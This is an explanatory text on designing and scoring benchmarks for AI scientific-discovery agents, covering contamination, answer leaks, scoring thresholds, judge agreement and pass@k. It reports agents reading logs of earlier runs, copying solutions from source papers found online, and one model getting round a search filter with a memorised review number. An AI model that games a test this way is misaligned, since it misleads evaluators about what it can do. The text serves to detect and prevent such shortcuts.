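Altering a law stops an agent from scoring by recalling the original, but it can also penalise the agent for a sensible prior, its belief about which laws are likely before it sees the data. Suppose an agent starts out considering the familiar law 99 times as likely as the altered one, and each noisy measurement favours the altered law by a factor of ten. The familiar law is still about ten times as likely after one measurement, the two are about equally likely after two, and the altered law is about ten times as likely after three.

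In a real laboratory, a reading that contradicts a well-tested law often comes from faulty equipment, so an agent that kept the familiar law after one odd measurement would usually be right. The same habit would always fail on NewtonBench, where every law is altered. Training an agent to do well on such a benchmark might teach it to distrust textbooks, which would make it worse at ordinary science. Pairing original and altered worlds guards against this, because an agent that assumes every law is altered will fail on the originals. Even so, half the worlds in *SciGame* have altered laws, far more than a working scientist would expect.

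Some alterations also break reasonable expectations about what a law looks like. In the altered davemaoite world, the simulator calculates the temperature from an adjusted pressure:

P′ = 36 + (P − 36)²/88

The permitted pressures run from 36 to 124 gigapascals. At both ends, P′ equals P, so the original and altered laws give the same temperatures, 619 and 831 K, and an agent that measured only there would see no difference. At 80 gigapascals, the original law gives 725 K and the altered one 672 K. The constants 36 and 88 come from the limits of the simulated apparatus, and a scientist would be right to consider such a law unlikely.

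Knowing many types of law also helps an agent recover altered ones. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, GPT-5.5 recovered the hidden law of optical dispersion by trying standard families of formulas. It tried Cauchy series, which add up inverse powers of the wavelength, and then Sellmeier formulas, which describe how a material responds near a resonance. A Sellmeier formula with an added infrared term fitted best. Physicists already use equations of this form for crystals such as beta barium borate, so the hidden law was not new to optics.

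A designer could measure this kind of knowledge with a broader recall test, asking the model for its twenty most plausible formulas, instead of the standard one, before showing it any data. If the altered law is among them, a pass shows only that the agent can use data to choose between formulas it could already propose.

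## Keeping the answers out of reach

An agent may recall a real scientific law from textbooks in its training data. A separate problem is that the training data may include the benchmark's own answers. No textbook describes the oscillator world, but Wiemann and colleagues published its law in May 2026, along with the simulator and the grading rubric. A model trained later may know that law before its first experiment.

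An agent can get the answers from its model's training data or find them during a run, on the web or in files from earlier attempts. Each route needs its own defence. For example, keeping a world unpublished doesn't help if the agent can open the log of a previous run in that world.

### What training on the answers can do

In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after training on 15,000 clean examples. It averaged 53.3% after training on a slightly smaller set that included three copies of the benchmarks' own data. On two of the six benchmarks, this contaminated version scored higher than a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

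Those benchmarks use exam-style questions, so the effect may differ in size on discovery tasks. A discovery world could be easier to memorise, though. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* notes that in DiscoverPhysics, a new seed changes the measurement noise but not the law. An agent that remembered one sentence about a world would therefore know what kind of law to fit in every run.

Leaked answers can also become more common in training data than on the web. Developers often use software filters to select the best web pages for training. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French language models, found that some of these filters rank benchmark questions very highly. If a filter keeps only the top 5% of pages and a benchmark page is among them, that page becomes about 20 times as likely to appear in any given batch of training text.

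### Private worlds

Wiemann and colleagues keep eleven of their 22 worlds private. They report overall scores on all 22, but hide the names of the private worlds in their results and offer researchers access to the full set on request. Memorising the public worlds does not directly help a model with the private ones.

Outsiders can't check the private worlds for faults such as unfair rubrics. Shetty and Braga-Neto, in *LLM-IDEA*, could show that two public worlds have this fault because they had access to the simulator and the rubrics. The secrecy is also incomplete. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, needs the rubric to grade an explanation, so grading a run in a private world presumably sends the answer to a commercial provider. The designers then depend on that provider not to train on it.

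A drop in score from the public worlds to the private ones would suggest contamination if the two sets are equally hard. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, recommends choosing the held-back part at random when a benchmark is released. Writing a matching set later is expensive and may produce easier or harder questions. Even with a random split, the test is crude, because each half has only eleven worlds and a single world changes its score by nine percentage points.

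### Why scores on eleven worlds and 22 worlds differ

Later papers often use only the public worlds, and their scores are not comparable with the original ones. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, present a method in which an agent maintains several competing causal models and revises them after each experiment. They compare it with a plain agent that runs on the same language model, GPT-5.5:

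| GPT-5.5 agent | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Wiemann and colleagues, all 22 worlds | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues, plain agent | 7.3% | 27.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues, EvoSCM | 56.4% | 63.6% |

The main text of *EvoSCM* mentions 22 worlds, but its results suggest that Zhao and colleagues used only the 11 public ones. Every five-attempt score they report is a multiple of 1/11. With 22 worlds, about half of the scores should fall between those multiples.

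The original 36.4% means that GPT-5.5 passed eight of the 22 worlds. From that total alone, its pass rate on the public worlds could be anywhere from 0% (no passes) to 73% (all eight), so we can't tell whether the plain agent's 27.3% is better or worse. The two unfair worlds also count for more in the smaller public set. The settings may differ as well. Zhao and colleagues limited each response to 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while Wiemann and colleagues used the provider's default reasoning settings.

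The reliable comparison is between the two agents that Zhao and colleagues ran themselves, and EvoSCM's advantage there is large. EvoSCM's score of 63.6% does not show that it beats Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 50% on all 22 worlds. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* uses only three public worlds, so one world changes its score by 33 points.

A later paper can still compare its results with the public leaderboard, which lists each model's average results in each public world. But an average over five runs doesn't show how many passed.

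### Fresh puzzles from a secret key

Openhagen Worlds generates its puzzles, so it can protect the answers in a different way. Lorup's program computes each puzzle from its family, its difficulty level, an index number and a key, which works like a password. The same inputs always produce the same puzzle, so every model can take an identical test. Lorup uses separate keys for training, development and testing, and never distributes the test key. Developers with the program can therefore make practice puzzles but can't reproduce the 2,208 test puzzles in the main set. A hosted service runs the test puzzles and reveals only the observations, whether the episode has ended and whether the agent succeeded. Lorup also excludes famous puzzles, such as finding a counterfeit among twelve coins, because a model could know their solutions even without a leak.

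A secret key hides the specific answer, but an agent can still learn in advance what kind of answer to expect. In one family of puzzles, the agent has to find a contaminated sample among 32, and knowing the task in advance doesn't reveal which sample it is. A key would be much less useful for the dark matter world in DiscoverPhysics. A program could move the invisible particles for every run, but an agent that had read about them would already know that they exist, which is the hardest part to discover.

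A hosted service also has to limit repeat attempts. If an agent could replay the same puzzle and learn each time whether its answer was right, it would identify the contaminated sample after at most 31 wrong guesses.

Test puzzles can affect a benchmark's design even when no answers leak. Lorup adjusted the harder "frontier" levels based on how one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did on the test puzzles, and aimed for a success rate of 10 to 40% at the top level of each family. That model's low scores on those levels are partly a result of the design, so they are weaker evidence of its ability than its scores elsewhere.

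### Marker strings

A marker string, or canary, is a distinctive sequence of characters that benchmark designers put in their files so that model developers can find the files and leave them out of training data. If a model can reproduce the string, the files were probably in its training data. Lorup puts a marker string in every distributed file and gives every observation its own identifying code.

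*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, puts its marker in its public files and on every private item, so a model that reproduces the marker may have learned it from the public files. If the model's developers never had access to those files, the private items have probably leaked. A program searches the logs for exact copies of the marker and then for near matches. A copy with one of the marker's 28 characters wrong is still 96% similar.

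Markers work only if they stay in the text and developers look for them. A blog post that explains the oscillator world in new words would carry no marker, and a model could learn the law from it. A model that fails to reproduce the marker may still have memorized the answers. *Excess Separability* adds that few designers have adopted markers. Four widely used benchmarks, including MMLU, have none.

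### Cutoff dates

Designers can also use material published after a model's training ended, as *SciGame* does with its laws from 2026 papers. Outsiders usually can't inspect a model's training data, so the designers have to trust the cutoff date its provider reports. The protection also weakens as newer models are released. The newest paper in *SciGame* dates from September 2026, so a model with a later cutoff may have been trained on all of them.

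One response is to keep adding new questions. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) presents SciConBench, a benchmark that takes its questions and answers from Cochrane reviews, expert summaries of the research on a medical question. SciConBench had 9,214 questions in October 2026 and grows every month. Its website tracks leading models on a fixed core set and on monthly panels of new reviews. A model that did well on the core set but poorly on the new panels might have memorised older answers, although the new questions could also be harder.

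A recent publication may still contain an old answer. Cochrane regularly updates its reviews, and most conclusions stay the same, so a model may have been trained on an earlier version with the same conclusion.

### Old logs in ARIA's virtual worlds

An agent can still find answers during a run even if they were never in its training data. ARIA's benchmark, by Rowstron and Chadha, places a system called Albert in five virtual worlds covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Albert is a group of language-model agents with separate jobs, such as proposing theories and running experiments. Each world has about five invented rules, and Albert gets three to six instruments and up to 24 hours to find the rules. Other language models count the rules in its final theory, with no penalty for wrong ones. Each language model gets three runs per world, and only the best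 counts.

In early runs, the agents could sometimes see logs or shared folders from previous attempts. Some tried to read them instead of rediscovering the rules by experiment. Rowstron and Chadha then isolated the runs from each other and restricted what the agents could remember.

Taking the best of three runs makes sense only if the model starts each one without access to earlier runs. If it can read the logs of its first two runs during the third, the three are more like one long run with three times the budget. If it can read another model's log, its score can also include that model's discoveries.

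*EvoSCM* suggests how much such notes can help. A smaller model, Qwen3.6, passed no DiscoverPhysics worlds by itself. When Zhao and colleagues gave it causal models that GPT-5.6 Sol had developed, it passed 40% of the worlds in a single attempt. They did this to test whether knowledge transfers between models, but the same transfer would be contamination in a test of independent discovery.

In *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, a longer version of their report, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) don't regard reading old logs as cheating, because earlier results are relevant evidence for an agent with a problem to solve. They recommend separate trials, explicit rules about what information is available, and records that link each observation to its experiment. Researchers can then test shared memory on purpose. In a second benchmark, where agents mix 40 compounds to make the best material, some versions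 of Albert could pass general strategies to later runs but not specific settings or answers.

In the published results, GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. Rowstron and Chadha keep the details of the worlds secret to keep them out of training data. Readers therefore can't check whether the permitted experiments could have revealed the rules the models missed, and the same is true of the private worlds in DiscoverPhysics.

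### Copying from the source paper

Agents with web access can look for the paper that a task came from. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (July 2026), Shao, Chen and colleagues audited 2,385 logs from 15 agent benchmarks. They called a score misleading if the answer or another shortcut was available, it contributed to the result, and the scorer gave credit for that result.

The problem was most common on Frontier Science, a set of science problems from OpenAI. Two models made 480 attempts each:

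| | GPT-5.5 | Kimi-k2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed | 283 | 211 |
| Passes judged misleading | 65.0% | 69.7% |
| Passes in which a published answer was the available shortcut | 60.8% | 65.9% |
| Pass rate, all passes | 59% | 44% |
| Pass rate, without the misleading passes | 21% | 13% |

In most of the misleading passes, the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution instead of deriving one. The last row, calculated from the figures above it, gives the share of attempts that passed without a detected shortcut. This share probably underestimates what the models could do without web access, because they might have solved some of the problems on which they took shortcuts.

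The judge was a language model, by default GPT-5.5, which was also one of the two models under audit. Shao and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on the logs of 53 runs. It caught 29 of the 38 runs that had copied a solution and wrongly flagged two of the 12 that had derived one. The other three runs had answered from memory without using any tools, which the audit was not designed to detect. If that sample is typical, the true share of copied solutions is somewhat higher than the audit found.

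Copying was also associated with higher scores. In a human-labelled subset, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.40 for the rest.

Five groups of logs in the audit contained no misleading scores. The problem in Frontier Science is mainly a risk for benchmarks that use published research and let agents search the web. DiscoverPhysics gives agents tools only for running experiments and fitting laws, so they can't look up the published simulator.

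### Clean-room search

Some tasks need web access. In SciConBench, the agent has to find studies on a medical question and draw a conclusion from them, but the Cochrane review that supplies the answer is also online. Jung and colleagues therefore place a filter, which they call a clean room, between the agent and its search tools. The filter removes search results that

- come from the site that publishes the reviews,
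- have "Cochrane" or the title of a Cochrane review in their own title, or
- appeared after the review with the answer, since they might repeat its conclusion.

When the agent opens a page, the filter also blocks the text if it contains "Cochrane" or the title of that review.

Jung and colleagues checked 150 search results and pages by hand and found that the filter had caught about 97% of the material that gave away an answer, including every copy of the reviews themselves. It missed only indirect leaks, such as news coverage of a review. About 7% of what it blocked was harmless.

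With the filter, the agents' F1 scores fell by between 0.02 and 0.17, and the best agent scored 0.34 out of 1. Jung and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of leaked answers, but the filter also removed harmless pages, which may explain some of it.

One model got around an early version of the filter by using a review's identifying number, memorised in training, to fetch the review from another database. Jung and colleagues closed this gap, but the case shows that the two routes can combine, since a model that has memorised where an answer is can look it up. The filter can also miss an earlier version of a review if its title was different.

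### Checking a finished set of runs

Many leaks come to light only after the runs are over. These steps, which draw largely on the method of Shao and colleagues, can find them:

1. Keep a full record of every run, including the prompt, each tool call and its result, the files the agent opened, the submission and the score.
2. Write down what the agent was allowed to use and what should have been out of reach. Reading files is normal in many tasks, so a log is hard to judge without this list.
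3. Search the logs for marker strings, the benchmark's name, the titles of source papers, and files from other runs.
4. For each match, check whether the agent used what it found and got credit for the result. An agent that opened a forbidden file but ignored it has not inflated its score.
5. Label a sample of runs by hand, including some without a match, to estimate how many leaks the search misses.
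6. Check that the experiments in each passing run support the submitted law. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Claude Opus 5 stated the correct law in 16.7% of its runs, but the judge never found enough evidence for it in the log. A correct law without evidence may be a lucky guess, so it is a reason to investigate and not proof of a leak.
7. Block the route and rerun the affected tasks, then report both scores. If a rerun isn't possible, report how many passes are in doubt.

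## Deciding whether one run passes

A run in DiscoverPhysics ends with a Python function and a short explanation, which the scorer must turn into a pass or a fail. The result depends heavily on what the designers check and how strictly. In *SciGame*, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate for the same submissions is 99% under one pass mark and 17% under another.

### Predictions, formulas and explanations

A scorer can check three things:

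| Check | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Run the submitted law on unseen test cases and measure the gap | A flexible curve can predict well without being the right law |
| Match of formula | Compare the submitted formula with the hidden law | A formula can miss on a small term that hardly affects the readings |
| Explanation | A judge grades the agent's account against a rubric | The grade depends on the judge and on the wording of the rubric |

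To measure prediction error, Wiemann and colleagues take the average squared distance between the predicted and true positions and divide it by the variance of the test trajectories, a measure of how widely the positions spread:

normalised error = mean squared distance / variance of the test trajectories

A perfect law scores 0, because the test trajectories contain no noise, and a law that always predicts the average position scores about 1. Without the division, worlds in which particles travel far would produce larger errors than worlds in which they barely move.

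*SciGame* instead compares each prediction with a tolerance:

e = |predicted − true| / (a + λ × |true|)

Here a is a fixed allowance and λ sets an allowance proportional to the true value. In the altered davemaoite world, the true temperature at 80 gigapascals is 672 K. If a were 1 K and λ were 1%, the scorer would accept an error of up to 7.7 K. The original law predicts 725 K, an error of 53 K, which is about seven times that limit.

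Matching formulas is harder than it sounds, because one law can take many forms. The designers of the davemaoite world wrote its law in two steps, with an adjusted pressure inside a linear formula. Multiplied out, it becomes

T = 654.7 − 1.964P + 0.02727P²

An agent that submitted this quadratic would have found the right law, apart from rounding, but a program that compared the text of the two formulas would reject it. The scorer for the Feynman equations avoids this problem by algebraically simplifying the difference between the formulas. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, a language model makes the comparison. It is instructed to accept rearranged formulas and to deduct marks for a missing term even if the predictions are close. Inaccurate constants can keep a submission from the top score, but they lower the score further only if a wrong sign or size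 changes the mechanism.

Explanations need a rubric. In SciGame's, the agent should describe correctly how the inputs affect the readings, give a valid comparison or scaling rule, and claim no more than its evidence supports. Each of these three criteria is worth 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is their average. In DiscoverPhysics, the judge rates the explanation from 0 to 10, and the scorer divides that by ten.

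### The DiscoverPhysics pass mark

A DiscoverPhysics run passes if its normalised error is below 0.1 and its explanation score is at least 0.9. Wiemann and colleagues call these thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and also report average errors and explanation scores, so their conclusions don't depend on one cutoff.

The limit on prediction, described as 10% error, is looser than it sounds because the error is squared. A typical miss can be as large as √0.1, or 32%, of the typical spread. If the test positions had a standard deviation of 5 units, a law could typically miss by about 1.6 units and still pass. The limit on explanation is much tighter, since it allows the loss of only one point in ten.

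Wiemann and colleagues print one run for each public world. Five of them show how the two limits combine:

| World | Agent | Error before normalising | Prediction | Explanation score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0965 | Pass | 1.0 | Pass |
| Hubble | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0244 | Pass | 1.0 | Pass |
| Fractional | Qwen3.5-397B | 0.0005 | Pass | 0.5 | Fail |
| Yukawa | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0818 | Fail | 0.3 | Fail |
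| Coulomb | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5553 | Fail | 0.5 | Fail |

The Yukawa run failed on prediction even though its raw error was smaller than that of the gravity run, which passed. This is probably because the test trajectories in the two worlds have different variances, so raw errors can't be compared between worlds.

The fractional run failed because its rubric deducts points for an inverse-square law, even though the simulator's force follows that law. When a run has near-zero error but a middling explanation score, there is good reason to check the rubric before attributing the failure to the agent.

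In the printed logs, "PASS" refers only to prediction, so the fractional run is marked "PASS" too. On prediction alone, GPT-5.5 passed 35 of its 55 runs on the public worlds and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 25. Under the full rule, on all 22 worlds, Claude has the higher pass rate, at 26.4% to GPT-5.5's 21.7%. Confusing the two sets of figures would therefore put the wrong model ahead, though some of the difference in ranking may come from the private worlds, which only the second set includes.

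### Right force, wrong prediction

In the Coulomb world, four of GPT-5.5's five runs found the correct force but still failed on prediction. One test case sends a particle straight at the source. The force is proportional to 1/r², so it grows without limit as the distance r shrinks to zero, and a simulation that moves the particle in small steps can change its velocity by far too much.

Simulators usually prevent this with *softening*, a small constant that keeps the force finite near the source. One common form replaces 1/r² with

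r / (r² + ε²)^1.5

where ε is the softening length. Far from the source this is almost exactly 1/r², and at the centre it falls to zero. One of the GPT-5.5 submissions had no softening, and its particle flew off to x = −252. Another used an ε of 0.02, which did not match the treatment in the simulator.

Squaring the errors makes a single miss like this decisive. A prediction that is 250 units off has a squared error of 62,500, so even if the other 999 predictions are perfect, the mean squared error is 62.5.

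Whether these runs should have failed is debatable. A law of motion should hold wherever a particle can go, and an agent could have fired a probe through the centre. But the softening is a numerical convenience, not part of the physics the world is meant to test. The prediction error would better measure whether the agent found the force if the designers stated the softening in the instructions or kept test particles away from the centre. Using the median error over the test cases would also let these runs pass, but it could hide a law that fails in part of its range.

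The scorer can also make a good law less accurate by adjusting its constants. An agent may declare up to five constants, and the scorer fits them to the agent's data before the test. In the printed runs, this fit uses at most four of the agent's trajectories, with five measurement times from each. In the gravity run, Claude Opus 4.7 had supplied the theoretical constant, 1/(2π) or 0.159, which the judge confirmed as accurate. The fit changed it to 0.191, 20% too strong, because that reduced the error on the noisy data by 7%. The run passed, but the adjustment probably caused most of its prediction error.

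One of Claude's runs in the Yukawa world failed on prediction even though it had the correct type of function and the correct screening length of 2. The agent had fixed the overall strength of the force at the wrong value. The scorer could adjust only the screening length, so the fit increased it to about 3.6 to compensate. The error was the agent's, but such cases would be easier to diagnose if the scorer also reported the result with the agent's original constants.

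In the Hubble run, the fit reached its 180-second limit without improving on Claude's starting values. The scorer kept those values, which happened to be good enough to pass.

### What separates a 7 from a 10

Wiemann and colleagues publish the full rubric for the Yukawa world, where the force weakens exponentially at long range. In shortened form:

| Score | What the explanation contains |
|---|---|
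| 10 | The screened force or its field equation, a screening length between about 1 and 4, and the correct roles of p₁ and p₂ |
| 7–9 | Screening in qualitative terms, but with a detail wrong or missing, such as the screening length or the role of p₁ or p₂ |
| 4–6 | A steady attraction, described as an ordinary field or power law, or screening with no indication of its scale |
| 1–3 | The wrong kind of field equation, or no weakening with distance |
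| 0 | Nothing relevant |

An agent might write that the force is attractive, behaves like 1/r near the source and decays exponentially farther out, with p₁ as the source's strength and p₂ as the moving particle's inertia. This answer scores 10 if it also gives a screening length of about 2, but should score 7 to 9 if it gives a length of 10.

The range allowed for the screening length is wide. At distance 4, screening leaves 5% of the force if the length is 1, 28% if it is 2, and 60% if it is 4. A wide range is reasonable because the prediction error already measures numerical accuracy, and the explanation score is meant to test the idea.

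The pass mark is harder to defend because it falls inside a band of scores. An explanation with one wrong detail passes if the judge gives it a 9 and fails if it gets an 8, and the rubric has no criterion for choosing between them. A designer could put the pass mark between two bands, or replace the bands with a list of yes-or-no items.

The judge doesn't always keep to the bands either. DeepSeek-R1's 1/r^1.5 law fits the row for 4 to 6 almost word for word, but the judge gave it a 3. In the fractional world, the same judge gave a 5 to an explanation that it placed in a very similar row. Neither score was close to the pass mark, so the inconsistency didn't change any results, but a two-point difference around 9 would change whether a run passes.

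### Weak and strict standards

*SciGame* judges every run by two standards. A run passes the weak standard if every prediction on the hidden test inputs is within its tolerance and the agent followed the rules of the task. The strict standard also requires the exact formula. The table shows the results for altered laws from 2026 papers when the agents chose their own experiments. Each row covers 72 runs.

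| Agent | Average explanation score | Weak pass rate | Strict pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.988 | 98.6% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.862 | 68.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.805 | 22.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.815 | 5.6% | 1.4% |

GPT-6 Astra passed 71 runs under the weak standard and 12 under the strict one. Its lead over GPT-5.5 also shrinks, from 22 runs to three, and a lead of three could easily be chance.

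One reason is that strong models often fit a polynomial, a sum of powers of the inputs, instead of looking for a formula with a physical rationale. With enough terms, a polynomial can follow almost any smooth curve over a limited range. It passes the weak standard if the test inputs lie in that range, although it may be very inaccurate outside it.

The strict standard can be too demanding. *SciGame* rounds its readings to the resolution of the simulated instrument, so the agent can't distinguish two formulas that differ by less than the rounding. An agent might therefore fail the strict standard because it missed an important term or because it left out one with no visible effect. A designer could separate these cases by testing the submitted formula well outside the permitted range, where an important missing term should produce a large error.

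GPT-5.6 Terra shows the opposite mismatch. Its explanations scored 0.815 on average, but its predictions met the tolerance in only four of 72 runs. The judge's instructions help explain this. The judge must respect stated uncertainty and accept an empirical relation without a deeper mechanism, and it doesn't see the prediction errors. An agent can therefore score well without discovering a law if it gives an honest and useful report, for example by correctly stating that the temperature rises faster at high pressure and admitting that it doesn't know the formula.

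### Does a better fit mean a better law?

The evidence so far comes from single runs and averages. Huang and colleagues directly tested the link between fit and scientific validity on the real datasets in SciLaws-Bench. They measured validity as the share of rubric items that a formula satisfies. For each task, they took every pair of models with different fit scores and checked whether the model with the better fit also had the higher validity score, counting ties on validity as half.

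The better-fitting formula was also the more valid one in 53.6% of 9,279 pairs, where 50% would mean no connection. Among pairs whose fit scores differed by at least 0.4, the figure was 66.4%. A large advantage in fit is therefore some evidence that a formula is more valid, but a small advantage is almost no evidence.

Ties make the connection between fit and validity look slightly weaker than it is. Each rubric has few items, so many formulas get the same validity score, and every tie pulls the figure towards 50%. If half of the pairs were tied, the better-fitting formula would be more valid in about 57% of the untied pairs, which is still a weak connection.

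A scorer also has to decide which of an agent's formulas to grade. Huang and colleagues scored the formulas that agents tried along the way on single-group tasks. GPT-5.4-mini's best attempt beat its final submission by an average of 0.14 in fit, while the gap for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 was only 0.03 to 0.04. Crediting an agent with its best attempt would be a mistake, because only the scorer can identify that attempt, using the hidden test data, and a scientist has to choose a theory without that help.

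### Prediction and insight in EurekaBench

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same gap in current research problems. Its 26 tasks come from six fields, including neuroscience, astrophysics and plasma physics. Each starts with an observation that puzzled specialists and remains only partly explained. The agent has up to four hours to experiment, usually with a simulator, and then submits a written mechanism, a program that makes predictions and a log of its experiments.

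The scoring has three parts. Constraint tests check that the mechanism doesn't contradict basic assumptions of the field. The program's predictions are scored for accuracy. Judges then answer yes-or-no questions, 306 across all the tasks, about whether a particular scientific insight follows from the mechanism. For example, the questions for a task on Antarctic ice shelves cover why ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched.

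| | Predictive accuracy | Insight | Tasks that failed a constraint test | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 | 29.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 | 28.7% |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 | 63.7% |

On average, the two best agents are just below scientists at prediction, although the paper's abstract says that agents surpass them. On insight, the two agents are far behind scientists. Accuracy is also a poor guide to insight among the agents. In astrophysics, five agents had accuracies between 67% and 70%, but their insight scores ranged from 34% to 63%. Across all tasks, excluding ties, the more accurate of two agents had the lower insight score in 39.9% of comparisons.

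An expert review found one way this happens. In a task about how a worm searches for food, the agent tuned the connection strengths between neurons until the model produced the target response. It then presented the tuned model as the mechanism, although the model fitted the observation without explaining it.

The gap between agents and humans is probably smaller than the table suggests. Geng and colleagues drew many of the insight questions from the findings of human scientists, which favored the human answers. An agent that found a different but valid insight would get no credit. Agents also didn't know which questions the judges would ask. When Claude Fable 5.1 received the questions in advance, the contribution of insight to its combined score rose by 32.5 percentage points on a neuroscience task and by 15.8 on a plasma task. Scientists don't get the questions in advance either, but the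 increases show that the agent could have answered more of them if it had chosen to investigate them.

A mechanism that fails any constraint test gets a combined score of zero for the whole task. GPT-6 Astra's insight score was 13 points lower than Claude Fable 5.1's, but its combined score was almost as high because it failed fewer constraint tests. Giving zero for any failure makes sense when a violation invalidates the mechanism, but it also means one mistaken verdict from a judge can reduce an otherwise good result to zero.

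### How far to trust the judge

Language models award most of the scores for explanation, validity and formula match, so a benchmark's designers should compare them with human experts. Huang and colleagues had five experts regrade samples of their judges' decisions without seeing the judges' verdicts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

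A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the recall test, the judge matched the experts' majority 89% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 52% agreement, so the kappa is 0.77.

| Decision | Exact agreement with the experts | Kappa, judge and experts | Kappa, between pairs of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model recall the formula? | 89% | 0.77 | 0.62–0.88 |
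| Does the law satisfy a validity item? | 92% | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| How much of the hidden law did the agent recover? | 67% | 0.84 | 0.74–0.90 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges agree with the experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. This comparison slightly favors the judges, because a majority vote of five experts cancels out some individual mistakes and is therefore easier to agree with than a single colleague. When the judges are compared with one expert at a time, their kappas are still respectable, ranging from 0.66 to 0.88.

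The last row has the highest kappa of the three, although the judge gave exactly the same score as the experts on only 90 of 135 submissions, because this version of kappa penalises small disagreements lightly. The judge was one level away on 43 submissions and further away on two. This is good enough for an average over many tasks, where small errors in both directions tend to cancel. A pass mark is more sensitive, because a difference of one level can turn a complete recovery into a partial one. DiscoverPhysics has the same weakness at the boundary between 8 and 9, and Wiemann and colleagues report no comparison of their judge with human graders.

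They discuss the risk of relying on a single judge. Claude Opus 4.6 grades every explanation, including those of Claude Opus 4.7, and might favour a model from its own family. They defend the choice by noting that it rated GPT-5.5's explanations higher at the smaller budgets. Opus 4.7 came out ahead only at sixteen rounds, by 0.61 to 0.59.

This rules out a large bias but not a small one. If the judge added 0.03 to the score of every Claude explanation, that alone would account for Claude's lead at sixteen rounds. GPT-5.5 would still lead at the smaller budgets if its explanations there were better by more than 0.03. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that the concern remains and say that several judges would be better. In *SciGame*, GPT-6 Astra is both the judge and the agent with the best explanations, though its weak pass rate depends on numerical errors rather than its own opinion.

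Adding a second judge takes little extra work, because it can grade explanations that the designers already have. Experts then need to read only the explanations that one judge passes and the other fails. EurekaBench uses two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are also among the agents it tests. The weak link between accuracy and insight appears with either judge.

Two judges can still share a fault, such as accepting a confident claim too easily. The EurekaBench judges can run the simulator to work out what a mechanism implies, so they may fill in reasoning that the agent didn't provide. When they counted only insights that the agent had stated and tested in its own experiments, Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. Experts who reviewed a selection of the submissions also thought some automated verdicts were too generous. A fusion specialist rated Claude Fable 5.1's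 work on a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, above the other submissions they had reviewed, but thought it was closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's.

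## Turning runs into a pass rate

The same agent can pass a world in one run and fail it in the next, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in the oscillator world, so designers run each agent several times. Wiemann and colleagues ran each of eleven models five times in each of the 22 DiscoverPhysics worlds, which gave 110 pass-or-fail results per model. They summarise these results as *pass@k*, the expected share of worlds that an agent passes at least once in k attempts. *Pass@1* is the share of runs that pass.

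### The formula

Suppose an agent passes a world in c of n runs, and someone picks k of those runs at random. There are C(n, k) possible picks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A pick contains no pass only if all k runs come from the n − c failures, which can happen in C(n−c, k) ways. The chance of at least one pass is therefore

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

An agent that passes a world in two of five runs fails it in the other three. There are ten ways to pick three of the five runs, and only one of them includes no pass, so the world's pass@3 is 90%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the runs include at least one pass. The benchmark's pass@k is the average over all worlds.

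The simpler calculation, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, uses the observed pass rate, c/n, and gives results that are too low on average. For example, if an agent passes a world half the time, its true chance of at least one pass in two attempts is 75%. Two test runs will produce no passes a quarter of the time, one pass half the time and two passes a quarter of the time. For these outcomes, the simpler calculation gives 0%, 75% and 100%, which average 62.5% when weighted by how often each outcome occurs. The counting formula gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average 75%.

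### Passing once and passing every time

A reader may care more about whether the agent passes every time. The chance that all k picked runs pass is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The two measures move in opposite directions as k grows. For example, two agents might each get five runs in each of ten worlds. The first passes two of its five runs in every world. The second passes all five runs in four worlds and none in the other six. Both pass 20 of 50 runs, so both have a pass@1 of 40%. The first agent's pass@5 is 100%, because it passes at least once in every world, but the chance that all five of its runs pass is 0%. For the second agent, both figures are 40%.

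The inconsistent agent is more useful to someone who can easily check each answer and discard the wrong ones, but its perfect pass@5 doesn't help someone who has to act on a single answer.

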